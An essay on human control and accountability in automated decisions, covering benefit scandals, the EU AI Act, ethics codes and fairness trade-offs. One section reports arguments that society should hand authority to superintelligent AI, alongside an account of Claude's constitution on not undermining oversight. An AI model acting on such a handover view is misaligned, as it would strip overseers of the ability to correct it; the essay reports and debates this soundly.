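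The second is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Some experts on autonomous weapons think a human must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed that control always has to come so close to the attack, though they doubted current military procedures would be enough for future weapons. If the benefits office accepts a hospital stay as an excuse, its software could satisfy the tracking condition by reliably taking such stays into account. To satisfy the tracing condition, a manager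 would have to know how the software fails and accept responsibility for it.

They also admitted that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. For example, software that discourages people from claiming may meet both conditions if that is what officials want it to do. Their account identifies who is answerable, but others still have to hold those people accountable.

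So the third premise does not generally call for case-by-case review. Tom needs someone who can find out why his payment stopped and reverse the decision, and an appeal can provide that. Other claimants need systemic oversight, meaning someone who watches for patterns and can change the software. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges who saw the same risk score used their discretion in ways that varied by race. Researchers could see this only by analysing many sentences together.

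Appeals and systemic oversight also avoid many of the drawbacks of reviewing every decision. If reviewing every claim would add more errors than it removes, it would be odd to wrong more people just to give everyone a named decision-maker. But an appeal comes too late when the harm cannot be undone, as with a drone strike. Review beforehand may be worthwhile in such cases, but only if the reviewer has enough time and information to make a difference.

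### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people object to a machine deciding their case even if they can appeal afterwards. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, connected this objection with individual justice, which means judging each case by its own facts and not by how similar cases turned out, and argued that only human judgement can provide it. Suppose Amina misses an interview at the benefits office because she is waiting for an ambulance with a neighbour who has collapsed. Software that has learned from past claims may have no category for this and treat her like everyone else who missed an interview. An official can see that it is a good excuse, even if no one has offered it before.

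The practical side of this argument is weaker than it was in 2022, because a language model could now read Amina's explanation and recommend accepting it. It is unclear whether the model would be judging her case on its merits or applying patterns from other people's excuses, but Amina might not care which if she got her money.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined several possible grounds for such a right and found none of them sufficient. Machines are usually more accurate than humans at tasks that both can do. People may value taking part in decisions about themselves, but American defendants normally take part through a lawyer, so the law mostly protects their choice of representative. Huq also doubted that human officials always consider individual evidence while machines only generalise, because officials generalise too, for example when they distrust young men with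 no fixed address.

He discussed an example from the philosopher Martin Smith that explains part of the unease. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, while a friend in the room judges by looking at it. If the owner is wrong, the guess was just unlucky, but if the friend is wrong, there should be an explanation, such as a problem with her eyesight. An office is like the owner if it treats Amina as a fraud because most people who miss interviews turn out to have undeclared jobs. If it is wrong about her, it may see nothing to investigate.

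Huq thought this difference mattered mainly for blame and deterrence, and that governments mostly use machine learning for prediction. That seems right for deciding which water pipes to inspect, but less convincing for benefit fraud, where the office is accusing Amina of something she has already done.

Huq tentatively suggested a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The machine decision would have to come from a system that does not rely on flawed data and meets the industry's standards. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. A well-calibrated system would have been less likely to make this mistake, but it would still sometimes make one like it, and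 the person affected would also need someone with the authority to correct it.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Huq thought machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and whether to accept Amina's excuse is partly an ethical question. An office could automate routine decisions and have people hear the excuses. But as Binns pointed out, human judgement may still be unevenly available. If only those who appeal have a person consider their case, confident claimants who write good letters will get more individual justice than people who are ill or speak the language badly. The office would have to monitor who appeals as well as who wins.

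### Two public failures

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. From 2013 it scored applications for the risk of error, using software that learned from past cases and took into account whether the applicant was Dutch. The software selected applications for checking, and officials decided what to do. Amnesty International found that these officials got no information about why an application had scored highly. Other parents came under suspicion without any algorithm, because officials were investigating the childcare agency they used.

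Much of the damage came from a rule that parents who could not account for a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, so a shortfall of a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of tens of thousands. Families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. The authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though it is unclear how many of these cases the debts caused. Parents appealed, but the highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019. A lawyer inside the tax authority warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

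The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, though Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the authority.

Better accuracy alone would not have prevented this. A perfect risk model would have found the parents who had made small mistakes, and the rule would still have ruined them. It might even have kept using nationality, if people who read Dutch less well made more mistakes on the forms. Officials were already reviewing individual cases, and that did not prevent the harm either.

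Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks that had been useful. The welfare agency had long compared claimants' reported income with tax records, and staff had looked into differences before demanding money. From 2015 the government automated most of this work. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Claimants then had to disprove any difference, sometimes with payslips that were years old, or owe a debt.

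Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, and flag her for hiding that amount each fortnight while on benefits, even though everything she had reported was true.

The government unlawfully raised about A$1.7 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in November 2019. It refunded or cancelled the debts, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible legal or disciplinary action. A later inquiry found that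 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

Accuracy would have helped more here than in the Netherlands, because with true fortnightly earnings the software would have raised far fewer false debts. But the inaccuracy was known. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way would need a change in the law, and from 2017 a tribunal ruled against the debts in several cases. The agency neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases and not the hundreds of thousands who paid without a challenge.

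Robodebt also used ordinary arithmetic that anyone could understand. The people in charge had the power to stop it and enough information to see that they should. The third premise is therefore necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since somebody outside the agency also has to be able to force it to act. In both countries, forcing the agency to act took journalists, lawyers and years of political pressure.

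### If AI decides better

Keeping people in charge can do harm where they make worse decisions than machines. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents pressed for a return to human decisions. The city then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. He also cites a study of people arrested for domestic violence. About 20 per cent of those whom judges released offended again, and the study estimated that machine-led decisions could cut this to 10 per cent. The estimate comes from past records, not a trial, and critics doubt that anyone can predict individual violence. But if it is even half right, relying on judges alone leads to repeat offences that could have been prevented.

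A return to human decisions is not necessarily fairer either. Huq pointed out that people can make more errors than software does and distribute them just as unequally. Some claimants may also find it less humiliating to explain their poverty to a machine than to a person.

Accountability doesn't always require giving up accuracy. Flint could have let the software choose where to dig first and still have answered to any household whose pipes it missed. The two conflict most when a person has to make the decision, as when a judge decides whether to release a defendant. Anyone who insists on a human judge has to explain why accountability matters more than sparing the additional victims of less accurate decisions.

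In November 2026 this became a public dispute between the leaders of AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios) that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reasoned that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

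Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human agency. Dean Ball, another OpenAI executive, had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the force driving society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

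Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). In many such cases, he said, more automation is desirable and "will save a lot of lives" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were efficient. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

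Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

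Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is clear only in extreme cases, such as driving a car and making laws. Deciding one benefit claim looks like a task, but deciding every claim in a country is an exercise of state power. Robodebt's software carried out a task almost from beginning to end, and it applied a rule that the Australian parliament had never passed. The size of the task matters less than whether people set the rule, whether those affected can challenge the result, and whether anyone can still withdraw the system. People can also lose control without formally handing it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will come to depend on financial and political systems that they no longer understand.

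Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development, generally ahead even of its broader ethical judgement. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use lies or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic also urges great caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back.

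The constitution's main reason for oversight is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anybody knowing, including the model itself, and people need to be able to find and correct the fault. A good record in ordinary use would not rule this out. In the constitution, Anthropic says it expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows. If researchers learned to verify a model's values, this reason would weaken, but the separate argument from accountability would not, because even a system with excellent values will sometimes be wrong about someone like Tom.

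## Do principles change what companies and governments do?

A short list of principles helped change how the medical profession behaves. Mittelstadt doubted in 2019 that lists of AI principles would do the same for AI development, because it lacked four things that medicine has.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Professional codes and fiduciary duties, which are duties to put someone else's interests first, hold doctors to that aim. A company that sells fraud software to a benefits office owes its main duty to its shareholders. If a fairer version would cost more to build, nobody at the company has the job of speaking for claimants. Mittelstadt accepted that hospitals also face financial pressure, but strict regulation limits how far they can put savings ahead of patients' interests.

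Doctors have also argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and scandals such as Tuskegee made them revise their standards. The American Medical Association's code now gives detailed opinions on a wide range of practices, while the codes of the two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and general by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines and rarely meet the people their work affects. A surgeon usually finds out when an operation has gone wrong, but an engineer who chose the training data for hiring software may never learn which applicants it rejected.

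Third, medicine has proven ways to turn principles into practice. For example, an ethics committee reads the consent form for a drug trial and can refuse permission, so researchers don't have to work out alone what respect for autonomy requires. Methods for building values into software existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise, but someone expelled from the ACM can still write software.

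### Which of these differences remain in 2026?

Legal accountability has changed most. The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, and companies that break the bans can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The rest of the law is taking effect slowly. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, it is expected to be fully in force in 2028.

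Courts have also allowed some lawsuits over AI to proceed. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, sue the software company Workday for discrimination, although other companies had turned him down. In 2025 a judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither ruling decided who was at fault, but both made it harder for a software company to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. Individual developers still work without a professional licence that could be taken away.

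Methods have improved somewhat. Since December 2023, organisations have been able to get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that an organisation has procedures for dealing with risks, but not that any particular system is fair. The more specific European standards are late.

The outcry over the Tuskegee study led to a 1974 American law that gave review boards power over research on human beings. The Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt could prompt similar reform of automated decisions, but software developers have no equivalent across their whole field.

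The conflict of aims has changed least. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. They are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so it is of little use to a member of the public harmed by the company.

Mittelstadt's most ambitious remedy was to license the developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems that are built for the public sector or carry elevated risks, such as facial recognition for the police. He thought it odd that society licenses doctors but not the people who build software to replace part of a doctor's judgement. A licence would help an engineer whose manager wanted to release an untested system, because she could reply that releasing it might end her career.

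It is hard to see whose licence would be at stake, though, when a large team across several countries built the system. There has also been little demand for licensing. American examiners dropped their licensing exam for software engineers in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings.

Legislators have mostly regulated products and organisations instead, which is closer to Mittelstadt's other proposals. He wanted independent audits, documentation of models and data, and case studies of commercial systems that developers could build up into precedents. He also wanted critics to examine business models, not only the conduct of individual engineers, because an engineer can follow every professional norm and still work on a product that should not exist.

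### Does reading a code of ethics make a difference?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM's code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

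Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas based on real cases, such as whether to report a problem or how much data to collect about users. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

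This result is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered at the company, so it tested what the code adds to a general reminder. And reading a code once is different from spending years in a profession that takes its code seriously.

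One incidental result is more encouraging. A dilemma about software that cheats a test resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, but some of the other students had. McNamara and colleagues suggested that well-known cases might influence developers where a code of ethics does not, which fits Mittelstadt's point about history. However, students who follow the news may differ from the others in other ways.

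Studies of ethics codes in other fields have had mixed results. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which simply having a code made no measurable difference to how often people behaved unethically. Codes help when organisations make them part of their culture and enforce them.

Later research suggests that software developers are often aware of ethical problems in their work. In 2023 David Widder and colleagues reported the ethical concerns of 115 developers they surveyed and 21 they interviewed, which ranged from simple bugs to the military use of their work. Many lacked the power to act on their concerns, because they feared for their jobs or because their employer had no reason to listen. A better list of principles would not have helped them much, though a right to refuse the work might have.

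### Tools for putting principles into practice

Developers who are free to act still need to know how. In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues reviewed 425 sources to find out what help was available. They sorted the tools they found into a grid by the five principles and seven stages of development, from the first business case to monitoring after launch.

The tools were unevenly spread. Non-maleficence had tools at every stage, including a program that removes unnecessary personal data and a procedure for privacy audits. The tools for beneficence were almost all for the planning stages. Across all the principles, very few tools were for deployment. Explicability had the most tools, especially for explaining a model's outputs during testing. Morley and colleagues thought it was popular partly because explaining an output looks like a mathematical problem, which engineers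 know how to solve.

Such tools may do little for the person who gets the decision. Suppose a lender turns down a woman's mortgage application because of her sex. A common type of explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved a much smaller loan, without mentioning the real reason.

Most of the tools were also hard to use. They came with little practical guidance, and even the free code took considerable skill to run. Morley and colleagues feared that principles included in a project's business case would be forgotten by the time the system was launched. Developers have far more tools now than in 2019, when this search ended, but tools can't remove another obstacle that Morley and colleagues identified. A company that does all this work alone bears costs that its competitors avoid. A law can remove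 that disadvantage by making every company do the work, which is one reason critics were suspicious of companies that preferred voluntary principles.

### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, helped to write the European guidelines of that name. In a presentation at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation, which he thought he had seen happen while working on the guidelines.

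In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta base their account on interviews with members of the expert group. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were specialists in ethics. Including trade associations, industry had half the seats.

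In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), however, the trade association's head, who was a member of the group, called the result a breakthrough by a very diverse group. Companies were not responsible for every deletion. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, disappeared after two academics, Floridi and Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw if it stayed.

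Metzinger's complaint that everything had become negotiable goes slightly too far. Under the final guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and a project should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But the guidelines do not list such projects, so each company can decide that its own is not one of them. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

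If the guidelines were meant to replace regulation, they failed. The AI Act included several of the red lines that had been dropped from the guidelines and set penalties for violating them.

| Red line proposed for the guidelines | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for kidnap victims |
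| AI systems that operate in disguise | requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | nothing, because military uses are outside the Act |

In 2026, legislators extended the bans to sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented and to AI-generated images of child abuse, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE.

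The charge that ethics guidelines delay legislation is harder to dismiss. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. That probably caused a delay of months. The postponement of the high-risk rules in 2026 caused a delay of more than a year, and the official reasons for it had nothing to do with ethics guidelines, so companies that want a delay can evidently get one without them.

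Floridi made his own list in 2019 of five ways to misuse ethics:

- *Shopping* is picking a convenient list from the "market for principles" that he and Cowls feared.
- *Bluewashing* is appearing more ethical than one is, for example by setting up an advisory board with no power.
- *Lobbying* is using self-regulation as an argument against a good law, or for a weaker one. This is closest to what Metzinger meant by ethics washing.
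- *Dumping* is moving unethical research abroad and bringing home the results. A company might train facial recognition on people in a country with weak privacy law, then sell it in Europe.
- *Shirking* is making less effort wherever ethics seems to bring less return. A social network might moderate posts carefully in English and hardly at all in the languages of poorer countries.

Most of these depend on motives, which outsiders can rarely prove. A company that publishes principles and opposes a bill may honestly think the bill is bad. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has ever given up business because of its principles. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, which meant giving up possible contracts. Google removed that commitment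 in February 2025. Morley and colleagues had warned that nothing prevents a company or country from switching to different principles when the old ones become inconvenient.

### From principles to law

The best argument for principles is that they gave governments a common vocabulary before any was ready to legislate, and so prepared the way for rules that are harder to withdraw. In May 2019, three days after the OECD announced its principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published 15 of its own, which Morley and colleagues found remarkably similar to the five in Floridi's framework. The European Union's AI Act later adopted a definition of an AI system that closely follows the OECD's.

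The European guidelines had even more influence. The same expert group later made 33 recommendations on policy and investment, according to the European Commission. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the guidelines the "backbone" of the Act's approach to trustworthiness, and the Act's preamble cites them by name. Most of the guidelines' seven requirements became legal duties for high-risk systems, with separate articles on human oversight, data, transparency, and accuracy and robustness. Care for society and the environment stayed largely voluntary.

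There might still have been a law without the principles. The Act also borrows heavily from product safety law, including the CE mark found on toys and kettles, and the Commission could have started there. But the guidelines probably determined much of what the law covers. Legislators working from product safety alone would have had less reason to address discrimination or people's right to an explanation.

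Some critics think the law is now too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real because they gave companies more time but didn't fix what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

### Is "trustworthy" the same as "acceptably risky"?

The idea of trustworthy AI became narrower as it turned into law. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argued that the Commission's 2021 proposal equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and allowed high-risk systems onto the market if their remaining risks were "acceptable". The final Act kept this test.

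Suppose a supplier finds that its benefits software will wrongly stop payments to one claimant in 500. Somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Claimants have no part in that decision, and Laux and colleagues objected that the proposal left it mainly to developers, who want to sell the product. Suppliers of systems for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including benefits, still assess their own compliance. Where an outside body checks compliance, the developer generally chooses and pays it, so that body has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again.

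Laux and colleagues also doubted that a single assessment before sale could establish trustworthiness, which an organisation has to maintain for as long as it uses the system. The Act's duty to monitor products after sale partly addresses this, but it does less about their worry that public trust may not depend on the system's quality at all. They found only nine empirical studies that fitted their question about trust in public-sector AI, none with participants from the EU. In one of these, from Japan, more people trusted a care plan made with AI if they learned that a human was still involved, an assurance an office could give even if the human changed nothing.

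*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading, in which the Act builds a system of governance around AI and a product's risk determines the kind of assurance it needs. Most people cannot inspect a kettle's wiring, but they can reasonably rely on its CE mark if somebody checks that manufacturers deserve it. The comparison works well for dangers everyone recognises, such as electric shocks, but people disagree much more about how many wrongly stopped payments are tolerable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) concludes that such judgements promote trustworthiness only if the people who make them have legitimacy. On that view, acceptable risk could be a reasonable standard, provided someone other than the seller sets it.

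### Principles without a new law

The United Kingdom chose to leave these judgements to its existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Each regulator was to apply them within its own field, using the powers it already had. If a British bank wrongly refused Leila her van loan, the financial regulator could examine how the bank treats its customers, and the data protection regulator could examine how the bank used her file.

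This approach uses people who know the industry, and it can adapt quickly. But it works badly where no regulator is clearly in charge. Recruitment has no equivalent of the financial regulator, so a rejected applicant may have to go to an employment tribunal alone. The government that wrote the white paper also expected to place a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles, but it lost power in 2024 without doing so. Its successor promised legislation on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. In 2025 Parliament passed a data law that makes it easier to automate important decisions, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The principle of contestability therefore has legal force through data protection law, not through the white paper.

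India's guidelines of November 2025 rely even more on voluntary action. They contain seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and advise against a separate AI law for now. Existing laws on data, consumers and online platforms are supposed to deal with most harms, while companies make voluntary commitments and a new group of officials coordinates policy.

At the end of 2026 the three approaches differ less in practice than on paper. An applicant rejected by hiring software in Paris or London must rely mainly on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data, because the AI Act's duties for such software don't start until December 2027. After that, applicants in Paris should benefit from tests and records that suppliers must produce even if nobody complains. India has already gone beyond guidance where its government wanted quick results. In February 2026, three months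 after the guidelines appeared, it issued binding rules that require online platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order.

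## Can principles settle moral disagreements about AI?

Giving a principle legal force does not settle what it requires. A judge deciding whether hiring software is fair faces much the same question as the engineers who built it. Philosophers raised this problem about medical ethics long before anyone borrowed its principles for AI. In 1990 the American philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress could not guide anyone in a hard case.

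### Principles as chapter headings

Clouser and Gert coined the word "principlism" as a criticism, according to Annoni's *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (2026). They thought a genuine moral principle was shorthand for a whole theory. For example, utilitarians who are unsure what the principle of utility requires can use the theory to work out which action would produce the most well-being. Clouser and Gert thought Beauchamp and Childress had borrowed autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill and justice from Rawls without the reasoning that supported each idea.

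Clouser and Gert argued that the principles were only chapter headings, listing topics worth thinking about with no theory to connect them or to show which should prevail. Justice was their main example, because people can accept the principle without having any view about which distributions are just. In a later book with Charles Culver, they wrote that such principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". They also feared that people would pick whichever theory suited them. For example, a lender might defend its software on utilitarian grounds if it increased total lending. If it didn't, the lender might appeal to autonomy instead, because customers had accepted the terms.

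Critics also complained that the principles mix moral rules with moral ideals. Everyone can obey a rule such as "do not deceive" at all times and towards everybody, so it is fair to punish people who break it. Relieving suffering is an ideal, which people are encouraged but not required to pursue, because nobody can relieve all suffering everywhere. Beauchamp and Childress replied that some help is a duty, especially for doctors, and the critics partly agreed, accepting that a profession can have special duties.

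That reply is harder to make for AI because, as Mittelstadt pointed out, developers have no equivalent of a patient. "AI should benefit humanity" may therefore be an ideal that nobody in particular has to pursue.

### A conflict within justice

Suppose the benefits office's software flags claims that probably contain an error. Of 100 claimants who filled in the form in their second language, 50 made a mistake, compared with 20 of another 100 who used their first language. In both groups, the software catches 80 per cent of the claims with errors and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the correct ones.

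| | Second-language group | First-language group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 50 | 20 |
| Errors flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Correct claims | 50 | 80 |
| Correct claims wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Total flags | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

Claimants who made no mistake have the same one-in-five chance of being flagged whatever their language, which seems fair. But a flag is right only 50 per cent of the time for first-language claimants, compared with 80 per cent for the other group. If officials stop the payment whenever they see a flag, half of the first-language claimants who lose their money will have made no mistake.

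The engineers could try to make a flag equally likely to be right in both groups. An improved version might still catch 16 errors in the first-language group but wrongly flag only four correct claims. Then 16 of its 20 flags in that group would be right, or 80 per cent, the same as in the second-language group. But it would flag only 5 per cent of correct first-language claims, compared with 20 per cent of correct second-language claims, so a careful claimant writing in a second language would be four times as likely to come under suspicion.

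Alexandra Chouldechova, an American statistician, set out the general relationship in 2017. If *p* is the true rate in a group, *c* the share of true cases that the test catches and *v* the share of flags that are right, then

share of others wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

The first term is 1 for the second-language group (50/50) and one quarter for the first-language group (20/80). If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, the share wrongly flagged must be four times as high in the second-language group. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. No software can satisfy both standards except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal true rates or the test never makes a mistake.

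Both results came out of the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. In response to the journalists' finding about wrong high-risk ratings, the company that sold the software said that a high score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right about the figures because the rate of recorded reoffending differed between the groups.

Each standard expresses a recognisable idea of justice. One protects people who have done nothing wrong from unequal suspicion, and the other ensures that the same evidence justifies the same treatment. Someone who sincerely accepts the principle of justice could choose either, as we would expect if Clouser and Gert's criticism is right.

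### What specification would have to add

Beauchamp and Childress never expected principles alone to settle such cases. In his 1994 reply to critics, *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp agreed that principles are abstract starting points that serve partly to organise and label. But he argued that Clouser and Gert's own moral rules, though more specific, were no better at resolving conflicts, because no set of norms could anticipate them all. In the final edition of their textbook, he and Childress accepted that until people have interpreted and specified the principles, "it is unreasonable to expect more than a classification scheme". They thereby conceded much of the complaint that principles are only chapter headings, and on their account settling disagreements depends mostly on how people specify the principles.

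The philosopher Henry Richardson worked out the method of specifying norms in 1990. It adds clauses about what, when, where, how, by whom or to whom, so that a norm fits a kind of case. For example, doctors who run clinical trials have a duty to their present patients and another to produce knowledge for future ones. Beauchamp described two ways to specify these duties. One forbids doctors to use their own patients in research. The other allows it if they tell the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. The second creates a new duty of disclosure, and Beauchamp accepted that ethics is partly "invented" in this way.

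For Richardson, a detailed rule counts as a specification of a norm only if anything that satisfies the rule also satisfies the norm. Beauchamp and Childress offered "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) explains why this rule probably fails Richardson's test. If a patient changed her mind but never updated the document, doctors who obeyed it would not be respecting her autonomy.

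Many technical definitions of fairness fail in the same way. The office might adopt the norm that wrongly flagged claims should be equally common in every group. If they were more common in one group, staff could comply by wrongly flagging more people in the others, which would not treat anybody more fairly.

To choose between the two standards in the table, a specification needs facts and judgements that the word "justice" does not contain:

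- *What a flag leads to.* If it stops somebody's rent money, protecting people who made no mistake is urgent. If it leads to a friendly phone call, a few more wrong flags matter much less.
- *Why the true rates differ.* If second-language claimants make more mistakes because the form is confusing, the office caused part of the difference and could translate the form.
- *How the office knows the true rates.* If staff have always checked second-language claims more closely, they will have found more of that group's mistakes.

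The office might then adopt a norm such as "if a flag stops a payment, claimants who filled in the form correctly must face the same chance of a flag, whatever their first language". Engineers can test this norm, but to write it, somebody had to decide that equal suspicion matters more than equally meaningful flags. Furlan makes this objection in general terms in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. Specification seems to depend on first deciding which principle takes priority, and without a way to compare rival specifications, each side can write its own preference into the rule.

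The finished rule can also hide the conflict. Richardson suggested respecting parents' reasonable choices for a severely ill newborn "so long as they respect the children's rights". This uncontroversial-sounding rule already gives any right of the child priority over the parents' wishes, and it leaves open which rights a dying newborn has, which is often the real dispute. An engineer who reads only the office's norm would likewise never learn that half the flags on first-language claims are wrong. Publishing the reasons and the table alongside the rule would largely solve this, but it would reopen the argument whenever someone disagreed with the reasons.

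David DeGrazia brought Richardson's method into medical ethics in 1992 and called the result "specified principlism". On this approach, a specification is justified if it fits coherently with the other norms and with people's confident judgements about cases. Coherence rules out some specifications, such as a secret definition of fairness in an office that says claimants may challenge its decisions. But DeGrazia's approach gives up the single theory that Clouser and Gert demanded. More than one set of norms may be coherent, and either fairness standard could belong to such a set.

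### Balancing and the common morality

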